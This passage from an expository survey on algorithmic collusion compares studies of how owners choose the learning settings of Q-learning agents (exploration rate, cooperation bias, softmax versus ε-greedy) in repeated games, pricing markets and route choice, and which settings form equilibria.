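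The exact equilibrium biases are uncertain, since some differences in the table are only 0.01. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the equilibria were at 0.02 and 0.04. But an unbiased pair was not an equilibrium in those runs either, and adding a bias of 0.04 raised a player's payoff from 1.20 to 1.55.

Owners do not always have a reason to add a bias. At α = 0.1, a small bias from one owner does not get the pair out of defection. No bias and a bias of 0.06 are then both equilibria, with payoffs of about 1.0 and 1.9 respectively. If u is 0.5 instead of −0.5 and α is 0.5, unbiased learners already cooperate most of the time in long runs, and no bias is the only equilibrium.

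Compte also tested payoffs with independent random shocks for each player. Unbiased learners with α = 0.1 cooperated in only 8% of rounds, because they rarely came to prefer cooperation at the same time. The equilibria with a bias still gave payoffs of about 1.6 to 1.9, compared with 2 under full cooperation. But at these settings, an owner gained very little by being the first to add a bias.

### Choosing all the learning parameters

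Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, reach a less favorable conclusion about cooperation. In their market, two firms choose among seven prices, and the cheaper one serves all customers. Each firm uses an ε-greedy learner that remembers its rival's last price. The firm's designer chooses the learner's α, ε and γ from ten values each, which gives a million pairs of settings. The researchers simulated each pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds and counted profits from all rounds, including those when the learners were still exploring.

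In the only equilibrium, both firms chose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22. Average profits were only slightly above the competitive level. The settings with the highest profits paired a fast learner that explored often with a slow one that explored little, and the slow learner earned more. The two firms' settings were not best replies to each other in this case, or in the earlier studies that found steady high prices. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that high prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and they regard such coordination as explicit collusion.

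This result contradicts Conjeaud's theorem less than one would expect from the two titles, because Conjeaud's definition of collusion also includes profits slightly above the competitive level. The results do differ in that two greedy learners were not an equilibrium in this market. The learners' memory, the larger set of choices and the inclusion of early profits could each explain this difference. When Carissimo and colleagues judged the learners only by what they had learned by the end, the equilibrium moved to ε = 0.44 and γ = 0.99.

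They also conclude that letting exploration fade, as many earlier studies did, is not a best reply. Their simulations do not show this, because designers could choose only constant exploration rates.

Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, found a similar conflict of interest among memoryless ε-greedy learners. The learners are drivers choosing among three routes, one of which is never slower than the others for an individual driver. If everyone takes that route, each trip takes 2 units of time, whereas it would take 1.5 if they split evenly between the other two. Drivers with identical settings could reach cycles with travel times below 2, but these settings were not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, drivers had different settings and cooperated little or not at all.

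Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, let owners choose among already trained policies and decide how these adapt to a new opponent. With equal costs, they found at least one collusive equilibrium for each type of algorithm they tested, including Q-learning. Collusion between Q-learners weakened when the game was shorter or the Q-values started lower. Unequal costs also reduced it substantially once owners could choose their strategies.

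### What owners know and can commit to

In the games of Conjeaud, Compte, and Carissimo and colleagues, an owner does not see its rival's settings before choosing its own, and neither can change them during play. The effect of a change by one owner depends on what the owners choose:

| Study | Owners choose | If one owner changes its setting |
|---|---|---|
| Conjeaud | Exploration rate | Any exploration against a greedy learner eventually ends cooperation, and the owner who explores loses |
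| Compte | Bias toward cooperation | Dropping a bias of 0.04 lowers mutual cooperation from 74% to 50%, and the owner who drops it loses |
| Carissimo and colleagues | α, ε and γ in a pricing game | At the most profitable pairs of settings, an owner can gain by changing its own |

Compte suggests that owners could find good settings by comparing versions of their program, as companies already do. They would not need to know the rival's settings, but those settings would have to stay the same during the test. Each payoff in Compte's table is an average over 90 runs of 10,000 rounds, so a firm might need a long time to detect a small advantage.

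If one owner in Conjeaud's game committed to a greedy learner and its rival could see this before choosing, the rival would have a reason to choose a greedy learner too. Without such a commitment, the owners may end up in the equilibrium with too much exploration.

### Softmax or ε-greedy?

Conjeaud, Compte, and Carissimo and colleagues all use ε-greedy learners, so none of them shows whether owners would choose softmax instead. For α = 1, the choice probabilities behind the 2006 theorems can be used to estimate the incentives. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), T = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, an owner's long-run average payoff is approximately:

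| | The other uses softmax | The other uses ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Softmax** | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| **ε-greedy** | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Softmax is the better choice whichever rule the other owner uses. When both owners use softmax, their algorithms cooperate almost permanently, and an owner who switches to ε-greedy loses that cooperation. Against an ε-greedy learner, softmax helps because it tries cooperation more often during mutual defection, and sometimes both learners try it at the same time.

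This advantage depends on the payoffs. With (0, 3, 6, 10), all four averages are about 3.0, so owners would have little reason to prefer either rule. The estimate also doesn't cover slower learners, for which ε-greedy exploration sometimes produced more cooperation than softmax in the 2006 simulations.
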